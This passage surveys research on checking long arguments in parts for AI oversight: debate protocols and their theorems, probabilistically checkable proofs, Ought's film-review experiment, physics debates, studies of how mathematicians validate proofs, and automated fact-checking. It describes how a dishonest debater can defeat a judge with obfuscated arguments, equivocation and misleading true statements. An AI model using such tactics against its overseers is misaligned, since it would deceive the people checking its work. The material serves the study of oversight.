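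Brown-Cohen and colleagues have long legal contracts in mind, where a single misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Human raters would see only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extend the method to questions on which people disagree. In their example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning, leaves out one study, and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would see a clear flaw in that study. If Bob disputes the estimate, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

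This extension requires that if every judgement's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of ratings grows with K², so the method stops saving effort once K reaches about the square root of the number of steps. The proof also uses large constants, and even with K = 1, the protocol as written needs millions of ratings of one disputed step. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how the required effort grows than of how much effort a real system would need.

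The main limitation is that the debaters, though not the judge, have to write and read the whole argument. Each debater must also predict accurately what a person would say about any step. The method cannot verify claims that have no complete argument of manageable length. For example, a model that wrote a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

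### Estimating the flaw instead of finding it

Prover-estimator debate keeps most of the argument unwritten but no longer asks Bob to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two models different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. After Bob's opening estimate for the main claim, each round goes as follows:

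1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of answers is.
3. If these probabilities imply a different figure for the current claim from Bob's earlier estimate, Alice gains when the difference is in the direction Alice named and loses when it is in the other.
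4. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

In a simplified version of the argument with four leaves, Alice presents all four at once. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with Bob's view that F is false, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. Alice then has to pick a leaf and say whether Bob's 75% probability that it is true is too high or too low. If Alice says "too low", Alice gains 0.25 when the leaf is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 when it is false. The average gain is zero, so Bob wins when neither side can locate the flaw.

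A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. Suppose Alice presents a sound proof of 100 steps, and Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. Bob's verdict on the theorem is completely wrong, but he gives each step a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low, so Alice earns only 0.01 for exposing one of these estimates.

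An honest Alice therefore needs an argument in which small errors about the parts can cause only a small error about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Let $z_1,\dots,z_q$ be the correct answers to the subclaims, $z'_1,\dots,z'_q$ a set of answers drawn at random from someone's estimates, and $M$ the rule that turns answers about subclaims into an answer about the main claim. The split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon>0$,

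$$\Pr[z'_i\neq z_i]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\quad\text{implies}\quad\Pr[M(z')\neq M(z)]\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

The condition has to hold however the errors in different subclaims are related. A low $\rho$ means a robust argument.

Their example is a majority vote among scientific studies. Suppose that 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works. At least 15 of the 60 must be wrong before the majority disappears. If each study has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the average number of wrong studies among the 60 is at most $60\varepsilon$, so the chance of 15 or more is at most $60\varepsilon/15=4\varepsilon$. This gives $\rho=4$. The same calculation covers other conclusions from 90 studies:

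| Conclusion | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 studies are sound | 1 | 90 |
| Most studies support the drug (46 do) | 1 | 46 |
| Most studies support the drug (60 do) | 15 | 4 |
| Most studies support the drug (80 do) | 35 | about 2.3 |

Adams and Levine's survey of 1,000 Democrats follows the same pattern, with $\rho=1{,}000$ for "all are Democrats" and $\rho=10$ for "more than 900 are". A proof that needs all its steps belongs in the first row. Replacing one 20-step chain with two 10-step routes to the same conclusion lowers $\rho$ from 20 to 10, but either route alone would also have $\rho=10$. The second route doesn't lower $\rho$ further because the definition allows errors in the two routes to occur together.

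The main theorem has two halves. Completeness means that an honest prover can win. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and every split is $\rho$-stable, then Alice has a strategy with an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ over $d$ rounds of splitting, whatever Bob does and however much computing power Bob has. Soundness means that a dishonest prover can't do as well. For any strategy of Alice's, some estimator holds Alice's average payoff to at most

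$$\frac{\text{share of questions Alice answers correctly}}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Soundness needs no stability, so an unstable argument may cost an honest Alice a win but doesn't help a dishonest one.

Bob's work is a multiple of Alice's that includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it creates an incentive for honesty in training but doesn't ensure a correct verdict in every debate.

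The theorem's first version was wrong. According to the July 2026 text, an earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected definition uses marginal ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error and joined the paper as authors. A marginal probability concerns one subclaim alone, while a conditional probability takes the answers to other subclaims as given. In the example with four leaves, each leaf has a marginal probability of 1/4 of being false, but the chance that the next leaf is false, given that all the earlier ones were true, is 1/4, then 1/3, then 1/2, then 1. A limit on conditional errors therefore rules out this distribution of errors, while a limit on marginal errors has to allow for it, which makes the corrected condition stricter about which arguments count as stable.

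The protocol can reject a true conclusion if every way the prover has of splitting the problem is fragile, even when the prover can answer every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. They also argue that one should distrust any conclusion that depends delicately on many imprecise human judgements. They give mathematical proofs as an example of reasoning that does depend on every part, and suggest requiring formal proofs for these in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. They would keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

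### How many judgements a fragile argument needs

A later protocol by Li and colleagues, including the three who repaired the theorem, shows that the fault lies with fragile arguments and not with the particular rules. Alice splits a claim into parts and states an answer to each. If Bob shows that the split is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there.

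Bob can pick parts to check at random, without knowing which are false. In the example where Alice reports 60 of 90 studies as favourable, a false conclusion means that she has misreported at least 15 of the 60, so a random pick has at least a one in four chance of hitting one. If the chance at each level is at least $1/\rho$ and the argument has $d$ levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With five levels of such votes, that is at least 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand debates would almost certainly expose Alice, whereas the full tree has 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, leaves. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives its guarantee for each individual question, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

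Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box, which can be questioned but not inspected. To be right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, a checker must ask at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ questions. When every step is needed, $\rho$ equals the number of parts in each split, so $\rho^d$ is the number of leaves. For a tree of 1,024 leaves, being right 90% of the time takes about 820 questions, which is hardly better than checking every leaf. The count includes questions that Bob answers by predicting what a person would say. The limit therefore still applies to doubly-efficient debate, because Bob has worked through the whole argument even though the judge answers only one question.

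The same divide appears in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which studies a single untrusted model that has to convince a checker, with no opponent. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method for doing this works for every computation that relies on a black box. The intuition is that if the result depends on every answer from the black box, the checker has to verify every answer. Spot checks are enough when the result would hold despite a small share $\varepsilon$ of wrong answers, and the number of checks needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. A result that tolerates 5% errors needs some multiple of 20 checks, whether the computation used a thousand answers or a million.

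Chen and colleagues also address questions that depend on earlier answers, as the steps of a chain do. With such questions, the model could see what the checker wanted to examine and then choose among many slightly wrong versions of the earlier answers. To prevent this, they require the model to send a short numerical summary of the answers at each level before any checking starts. In one version of the method, the number of checks then also grows with the number of levels. They suggest making a computation more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against random errors but not against shared mistakes.

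### Proofs that a few random checks can test

Much better methods exist when the rules for a correct step are fully explicit, as they are in a formal proof. A computer can rewrite such a proof in a longer format, called a probabilistically checkable proof, that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Sudan explains in *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs* that every valid theorem has a proof in this format that the checker always accepts, and that the checker rejects any supposed proof of a false claim with a probability that doesn't shrink as the proof gets longer.

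Harsha and Sudan, in *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity*, built a probabilistically checkable proof in which the checker reads 16 bits and rejects a false claim with probability close to 1/2. Ten independent tests read 160 bits and miss a false claim about once in 1,000 tries. In an ordinary proof of 1,000 steps with one bad step, checking ten randomly chosen steps would miss the error 99 times in 100.

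The new format works because it spreads every error over the whole text. For example, one simple code lists, for every possible selection of positions in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. Changing one bit of the string changes the entry for every selection that includes that position, which is half of them. If a checker has the lists for two different strings and compares the same randomly chosen entry in both, there is therefore a 50% chance of noticing that the strings differ, even if they are a million bits long and differ in a single place.

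A cheat might write a table that doesn't come from any string. To test for this, the checker can choose two selections at random and check that their entries agree with the entry for the positions in exactly one of the two. *Probabilistically checkable proofs* (Sudan, 2009) describes the general principle as random consistency checks on proofs in a carefully chosen format. The simple code would be useless for real proofs, because a string of 100 bits needs a table of 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Harsha and Sudan's version expands a proof to slightly more than the cube of its original length, so a proof of a million bits would still become one of more than 10¹⁸ bits.

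A rejection shows that the text isn't a correct proof, but not which step the author should fix. The failed test involves a few bits of the rewritten text, each of which may depend on many lines of the original. In debate, by contrast, the verdict depends on someone identifying the faulty step. The guarantee also covers only false claims, so the checker may accept a flawed proof of a true theorem.

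These methods don't carry over to arguments whose steps need human judgement. To rewrite a proof, a computer needs the exact rule that makes each step correct, and nobody can write down the rule a person uses to judge whether a contract clause is fair or a study is well designed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the theorem behind probabilistically checkable proofs is false for computations that consult a black box.

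## Experiments with people who check arguments in parts

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published by the research organisation Ought in 2020, directly tested factored evaluation by examining how reliably people can judge one step of an argument without seeing the rest. The experiment used human participants and film reviews, with no AI models.

### Claims about film reviews

An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and this opinion counted as the correct answer. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then built a tree of evidence for it, with subclaims under the main claim and quotations from the review under each subclaim. A second expert read the review and added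 quotations that counted against each part of the tree.

The judges did not see the review and saw only one step of a tree at a time. Some read the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. At least four people judged each step. One failed step was enough to reject the claim, as in a proof. Some people judged several steps of the same tree, so Ought asked them whether this had given them extra information and discarded their judgments if it had.

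Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each tree had three versions. At depth 0 judges saw the claim alone, at depth 1 they saw it with quotations, and at depth 2 the tree had subclaims and an average of 4.2 steps. Judges made 2,722 judgments across the three versions, 1,552 of them at depth 2.

The depth 0 version tested whether people could guess the answers, and they couldn't. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims.

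Ought combined the estimates for each step by taking a chosen percentile of them, and passed the step if that value was above a chosen threshold. With the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, for example, a step passes if roughly three quarters of its judges gave estimates above 50%. The table gives the results for the settings that accepted the most true claims at each depth while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

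| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2 the method detected 96% of false claims but accepted only 42% of true ones. Even a fairly low rate of false alarms on single steps could account for the low acceptance rate. If judges had wrongly and independently failed 19% of the steps in trees for true claims, about 42% of trees with 4.2 steps would have passed.

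Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and the results changed sharply with them. At depth 2, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gave a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.59. The median with a threshold of 75% gave a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.55. This setting was barely useful, since rejecting every tree would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The precision of 0.91 comes from only 11 accepted trees, 10 of which were correctly accepted. A standard 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 59% to nearly 100%, and it doesn't account for the choice of settings.

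The best setting at depth 2 effectively gave each judge a veto. With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate, so one person who put a step well below 23% could cause the whole tree to be rejected. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert thought the claim was false. This may be why the lowest estimate was more useful than the average. But a veto rule becomes stricter as more judges are added, and Ought did not use the same number of judges for every step.

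The experiment can't show that splitting an argument further helps. The method judged 34 of 49 trees correctly at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1, and some depth 2 judges had more text to work with. No group of judges read whole trees, so it is hard to separate the accuracy lost by splitting arguments from the accuracy lost by relying on short quotations. The experts were also Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose and were told to choose claims that suited depth 2 trees. The results support the modest conclusion that people who see single steps can pick out some bad arguments.

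### Faults outside the steps

Ought also examined each mistake made using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, when nine trees for false claims passed and 12 trees for true claims failed. In eight of the nine wrongly accepted trees, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. Eight of the nine also had steps that were too complex.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world although China had banned the film. Its four subclaims were that the reviewer:

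- emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history
- emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism
- described its politically charged reception
- was excited that it was spreading despite the ban

The reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. A very strict judge could have rejected the top step, because the subclaims don't strictly imply the claim. But Ought asked how likely the claim was, and on this evidence it looked likely. The fact that made it false was missing from the tree, and a judge can't mark a missing line as wrong. The second expert could reply only with quotations and had no sentence to quote that pointed out the gap.

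In other trees the quotations were genuine but the rest of the review cancelled them. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of the characters was a college graduate. If $S$ is a subclaim, $q$ a quotation and $t$ the full review, Ought describes such cases as

$$P(S\mid q)>0.6\quad\text{but}\quad P(S\mid q,t)<0.1$$

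A judge who read only $q$ and answered 65% gave a reasonable answer, because the quotation was accurate and the claim was probable given the quotation. The quotation was misleading because it didn't represent the other 5,000 or so characters of the review, which no judge saw. A 200-character rebuttal often couldn't correct the impression, because the evidence against it was scattered over many sentences.

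The same limit caused some true claims to be rejected. A review might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quotation conveys the effect of the whole passage. Such indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 wrong rejections. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12.

A fact-checker with an encyclopedia can search it for contrary evidence, but Ought's judges could use only what other people had selected for them. Giving every judge the full review would solve this problem for a one-page text, but doing the same with a library of documents would defeat the purpose of factored evaluation. Ought suggested letting the second expert reply with claims as well as quotations, for example "nothing here shows that the reviewer liked the politics", but had not yet tested this.

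### Debates about physics

The trees in Ought's experiment were small enough that an expert could see what was wrong with them. Barnes and Christiano found that even experts can fail to find the flaw in a larger argument. They had people debate physics problems, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Several collaborators on the research took part in many of the debates.

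The first judges, recruited through an online platform for study participants, judged poorly, apparently because many were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano then added a screening test, which required judges to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could therefore follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the harder debate problems themselves, much like a person supervising an AI system that knows more than they do.

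In early debates, dishonest debaters won by dodging questions, shifting between meanings of an ambiguous word, or making true statements that gave a false impression. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to counter each tactic. Debaters had to state explicit claims, and the debate then focused on one of them. To stop a debater from changing a definition later, the opponent could question that debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. These changes helped against the simpler tactics but not against obfuscated arguments.

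Barnes and Christiano used example problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The dishonest argument for each problem was a tree with the wrong answer at the top, for instance that something speeds up. The level below had subquestions whose answers together implied the wrong answer, and each subquestion had subquestions of its own. Such a tree is flawed if the answers at one level don't imply the answer above them, or if one of the answers is clearly worse than the honest alternative.

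Nobody found an easy way to locate the flaw without inspecting every part of the tree. At each early branch, it was unclear which half contained the flaw. As in the theoretical examples, the honest debater could be sure the argument had a flaw without knowing where it was. In the ball problem, the honest debater's estimates for the parts were the same as those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

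Judges also couldn't reject such arguments just for being long and dependent on many parts, because honest arguments often were too. An experienced physicist may distrust an approach because it looks messier than the usual solutions to similar problems. That suspicion may be justified, but it is hard to defend to a layperson step by step.

This evidence is weaker than the theoretical example in one respect. If factoring RSA-2048 is infeasible, nobody can find the false half of the argument about its factors. In the physics debates, the only evidence that a flaw was hard to find was that the participants couldn't find it easily. Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could, and they presented example trees rather than win rates. The debates show that people can build such arguments in ordinary language about ordinary physics, but nobody has measured how often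 the tactic would work or whether it works as well in other subjects.

### Proofs with a clear mistake

Researchers in mathematics education have studied people who check a whole argument alone. Selden and Selden, in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), gave eight undergraduates four short arguments by students, all meant to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, reports that these undergraduates performed at chance level at first, but improved as the interviewer's questions made them reflect.

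Weber gave the same four arguments, and up to four harder ones, to eight research mathematicians and asked them to think aloud. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), used the same four arguments, one of Weber's harder ones and a new one about calculus. Their participants were 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England. The table shows how many people in the two later studies accepted each argument.

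| Argument | Weber's mathematicians | Loughborough mathematicians | Loughborough students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisibility, muddled algebra | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Divisibility, by contradiction | 7 of 8 | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Divisibility, with a gap | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| Divisibility, assumes the conclusion | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Infinitely many primes of a certain form | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
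| Calculus | Not used | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

Three of the arguments contain clear mistakes: the muddled one, the one that assumes its conclusion and the one about primes. All 20 mathematicians rejected all three. The students rejected them in 26 of 54 verdicts, or 48%, which is no better than chance. The mathematicians' true error rate could still be fairly high. If each had a 14% chance of missing a given mistake, all 20 would still catch it about once in 20 tries. The arguments were also short and of undergraduate difficulty.

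The mistake in the argument about primes is the ordinary false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. But 9 leaves remainder 1, and its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. A judge who saw only this claim could refute it, just as a fact-checker could refute a wrong date.

The argument that assumes its conclusion is different because its faulty step is a correct inference. It begins with a number n whose square is a multiple of 3 and immediately infers that n = 3m for some whole number m. This inference is the theorem itself, so a judge who knew the theorem and saw only this step would approve it. To see that the argument assumes what it set out to prove, a judge must compare the step with the theorem. Weber's mathematicians did so and rejected the argument. One of them remarked that an author who assumes the conclusion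 is obviously going to get the correct answer.

The argument with a gap goes from n × n = 3x straight to "3 divides n". The conclusion is true because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide at least one of its factors. All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed that this theorem would fill the gap, but they disagreed about whether a student could rely on it without saying so. Two accepted the argument, five rejected it, and one said it depended on what the class had already proved. A team that wanted to split a proof among separate judges would therefore first have to tell each judge the theorem to be proved and which other results the author may assume.

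Most of these verdicts record only whether a reader accepted or rejected the argument, so a reader who rejects a flawed argument for a wrong reason still counts as correct. Weber describes an earlier study with Alcock in which 13 students read a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them gave a legitimate mathematical reason.

### How mathematicians check a step

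Weber also recorded what his participants did with each line. They judged 225 assertions in all, accepting 122 at once without comment and rejecting 20. In six cases they couldn't decide. In the remaining 77 they hesitated at first and then found a reason to accept the assertion:

| Reason for accepting the assertion | Cases |
|---|---|
| A short but rigorous proof | 15 |
| An informal argument | 33 |
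| Examples | 19 |
| Other reasons | 10 |

Mathematicians would not allow a published proof to justify a general statement with examples alone. In one of the 19 cases, a mathematician needed to know whether 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even number a. They worked out 3² + 1 = 10, saw that it fitted, and moved on. The statement is true, but one example doesn't prove it. Another participant tested a formula on the number 8, although the argument concerned only numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

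The participants took these shortcuts with some care. They said that their knowledge of number theory helped them choose examples, and in seven of the 19 cases they used an example to see why the statement had to hold in general. Weber suggests that they may have seen how to turn an informal check into a proof, or may have wanted high confidence rather than certainty, but his data can't show which. If they wanted only high confidence, the small doubts that remained would add up over a long proof.

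Seven of the eight mathematicians checked the structure of the argument, mainly which assumptions it made, before they checked individual lines. Several said that they first read a proof through to get the general picture, but the eye movements that Inglis and Alcock recorded don't support this. On average, mathematicians had used half of their reading time on a proof before they first looked at its last line, and students had used 66%. One mathematician said she scanned proofs before reading them closely, but her eye movements showed that she didn't. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, found no sign that mathematicians skimmed research papers either.

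The mathematicians looked from one line to another more often than the students did, about 79 times per proof compared with 53, and most of the additional movements were between neighbouring lines. Mathematicians spent 45% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 55% for students. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. Total reading time did not differ significantly.

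Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reasons that connect one line to the next. To test this, they counted how often readers of the argument about primes looked from a line to the one before it and back again. Mathematicians made 14.9 more of these movements where a line needed justification than where it didn't, while students made 5.0 more. Part of this gap may be due to the mathematicians moving between lines more in general, and eye movements don't show what a reader was thinking. Still, the pattern fits the idea that checking a proof is largely a matter of checking connections, which a judge who saw each line without its neighbours could not do. This pattern may not be specific to checking, since Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found almost no difference in reading behaviour between people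 reading to check a proof and people reading to understand it.

### When experts disagree about a step

The mathematicians agreed about false statements but disagreed about how much an author may leave out. Six of the 12 at Loughborough accepted the calculus argument, which derives the integral of 1/x from a limit. One mathematician objected that textbooks usually define the logarithm as this integral and then use it to define the exponential function, so the argument's starting point was unclear. Another thought it was probably valid but had a lot of calculus "hidden under the hood".

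A sample of 12 is too small to show whether such splits are common. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013) therefore asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a single argument in undergraduate calculus, and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Most of those who accepted it still did so after reading an objection from other mathematicians. If they had merely overlooked the problem, more should have changed their minds, so the two sides probably had different standards.

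Mathematicians disagree much more about some kinds of argument than others. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that agreement was above 98% on three of them, two textbook proofs and an argument that relied only on examples, which everyone rejected. Of the other two, 62% accepted a proof that used a computer and 39% accepted one that consisted of a picture. A second judge will therefore usually confirm the first judge's verdict on a standard kind of inference, but the verdict on an unusual one depends on who checks it.

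A judge's evaluation of an argument can also depend on who the judge thinks wrote it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged six arguments that supposedly came from either colleagues or undergraduates, and their evaluations of identical arguments varied with the supposed author. Six of Weber's eight participants also said that they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. They generally expected a student to justify more, and four said they would be quicker to assume that a strange line from a student was wrong. Hiding the author's name would remove this influence, but each judge would then need an explicit rule for how large a gap to allow.

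## Studies of checking facts claim by claim

Two fact-checkers who judge the same claim in a biography usually agree. Min and colleagues measured this with biographies of 183 people written by three commercial systems, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. For a tenth of the data, two people judged every claim, and their verdicts matched for 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. About 70% of the disagreements concerned claims that were open to debate. One such claim was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. His Wikipedia article has "inventor" in its title, but according to Wikipedia, Alexander Graham Bell had invented a metal detector decades before Fischer patented his.

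The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and each cost about $4 to check. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of PerplexityAI's, even though PerplexityAI could search the web.

### Automatic checking

Min and colleagues then automated the judgements. For each claim, their program retrieved five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and prompted a language model to label the claim true or false. One version added a second test, which hid each word of the claim in turn and used Wikipedia text to estimate how likely that word was.

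The table shows results for ChatGPT's biographies, which human judges scored at 58.3%. F1 measures how well a verifier finds unsupported claims. It combines the share of flagged claims that lack support with the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags, and a perfect verifier scores 1.

| Verifier | Estimated score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without evidence | 90.1% | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 65.1% | 0.80 |
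| Small Llama model with passages and the second test | 58.7% | 0.71 |

The small model estimated the score almost exactly, although it was worse than ChatGPT at judging single claims. It wrongly accepted some claims and wrongly rejected others, and these mistakes cancelled out in the score, whereas ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims. This cancelling makes an average more accurate but doesn't help in judging a single proof.

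Min and colleagues also examined 30 mistakes that ChatGPT made when checking claims against passages it was given. In 70% of them, the passages contained no direct evidence about the claim, and in another 17%, an unrelated passage distracted the model. Only one mistake came from misjudging the right passage. The hard part of checking a fact was therefore finding the evidence. There is usually no passage to find for a step in a derivation, so checking it depends entirely on judgement.

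In 2024, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the method beyond Wikipedia. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE uses a language model to split a long answer into facts, run web searches for each one and judge it from the results. Later systems mostly refine this design. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and FaStFact runs fewer searches by first settling the claims the model is already confident about. FaStFact also collects longer passages from each document, because short search snippets often omit the evidence.

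By 2026, models rarely distorted a text when they split it into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims, which found one that misstated the original and 13 that a reader couldn't understand without context. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages. Correcting the splits by hand changed the scores of the 120 passages by only 0.006 on average.

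### How large a claim should be

The same text can be split faithfully into claims in more than one way. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, cite counts ranging from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography, depending on the method. Their example is the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". A splitter could keep it whole or divide it into three claims, about the medal, the event and the year. Min and colleagues' annotators made the same kind of choice when they split 18% of the claims in the model's draft further and merged 34%.

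How a text is split into claims affects its score. The short biography of Einstein, which gets his year of death wrong, has three true claims out of four and scores 75%. If the splitter also listed "Einstein was born" and "Einstein died", the score would rise to five out of six, or 83%. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, points out that a splitter can also raise a score by paraphrasing true claims or silently correcting a false one. Huang proposes measuring whether the claims cover the whole text, whether the text supports each of them, and how little they overlap. A splitter needs to do well on all three, since one that returned the text unchanged would be complete and correct but useless. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds that claims should suit the particular verifier that will judge them.

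Claims extracted from the same text often overlap. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, split biographies into an average of 43.5 claims each, and a filter that removed duplicates left 24. The share of claims that passed hardly changed, falling from 33.0% to 32.3%, because the duplicates were about as accurate as the rest.

The verdict on a proof depends less on the size of its steps, provided that every judgement is right. Dividing a valid step gives smaller valid steps, and dividing an invalid one leaves at least one invalid step, so the verdict stays the same. If judges can make mistakes, however, each additional step gives them another chance to mark a valid step as invalid.

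### Putting the context back

Cutting a sentence out of a text can remove information that a judge needs. Replacing "she" with a name is often not enough. Gunjal and Durrett's sentence about the medallist comes from a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. The claim "Ann Jansson won a medal" may still match evidence about another person with that name.

Gunjal and Durrett tested a verifier on 726 claims from model-written biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A verdict counted as correct only if it agreed with the human label and rested on the right person's page. Without added context, the verifier judged 68.7% of the claims correctly, but its detection rate was only 22.4%, because some page usually seemed to support a false claim. Three ways of rewriting the claims raised overall accuracy to between 73% and 76%, but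 the best detection rate was still only 38.8%. The biographies were chosen for their ambiguity, so these figures reflect a difficult case rather than typical performance.

Too much context causes a different problem. In another of Gunjal and Durrett's examples, a rewriting step turns "The album was released in 2018" into "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the evidence confirms the year but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, a verifier will reject the whole claim, and the reader may wrongly conclude that the year is wrong. They estimated that unnecessary context could have this effect on 1.7% of claims with SAFE's rewriting instructions and 9.6% with a simpler prompt. When a claim includes details from neighbouring claims, any of them can make it fail, so a rejection doesn't show which part was at fault.

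Their remedy is a "molecular" fact, which identifies its subject uniquely but adds as little as possible. If several wordings do this, they prefer the one that the most documents would support. "Jason Martin, a rugby player" is therefore better than "Jason Martin, a former player for the North Queensland Cowboys". *TriQua* (2026) instead stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with qualifiers where needed.

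Wanner and colleagues give their verifier a short claim and its context separately, and it judges only the short claim. For example, "He began his wrestling career" is true of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. A rewriting step added a different wrestler's real name, and a verifier that judged the rewritten claim rejected it. When given both versions, the verifier accepted the short claim.

They applied several combinations of these methods to the same biographies from 12 language models:

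| What the verifier judged | Claims per biography | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims alone | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Short claims beside the original sentence | 43.5 | 41.5% |
| Short claims rewritten with context | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Claims split from a rewritten sentence | 45.5 | 44.6% |
| The same claims beside that sentence | 45.5 | 61.5% |

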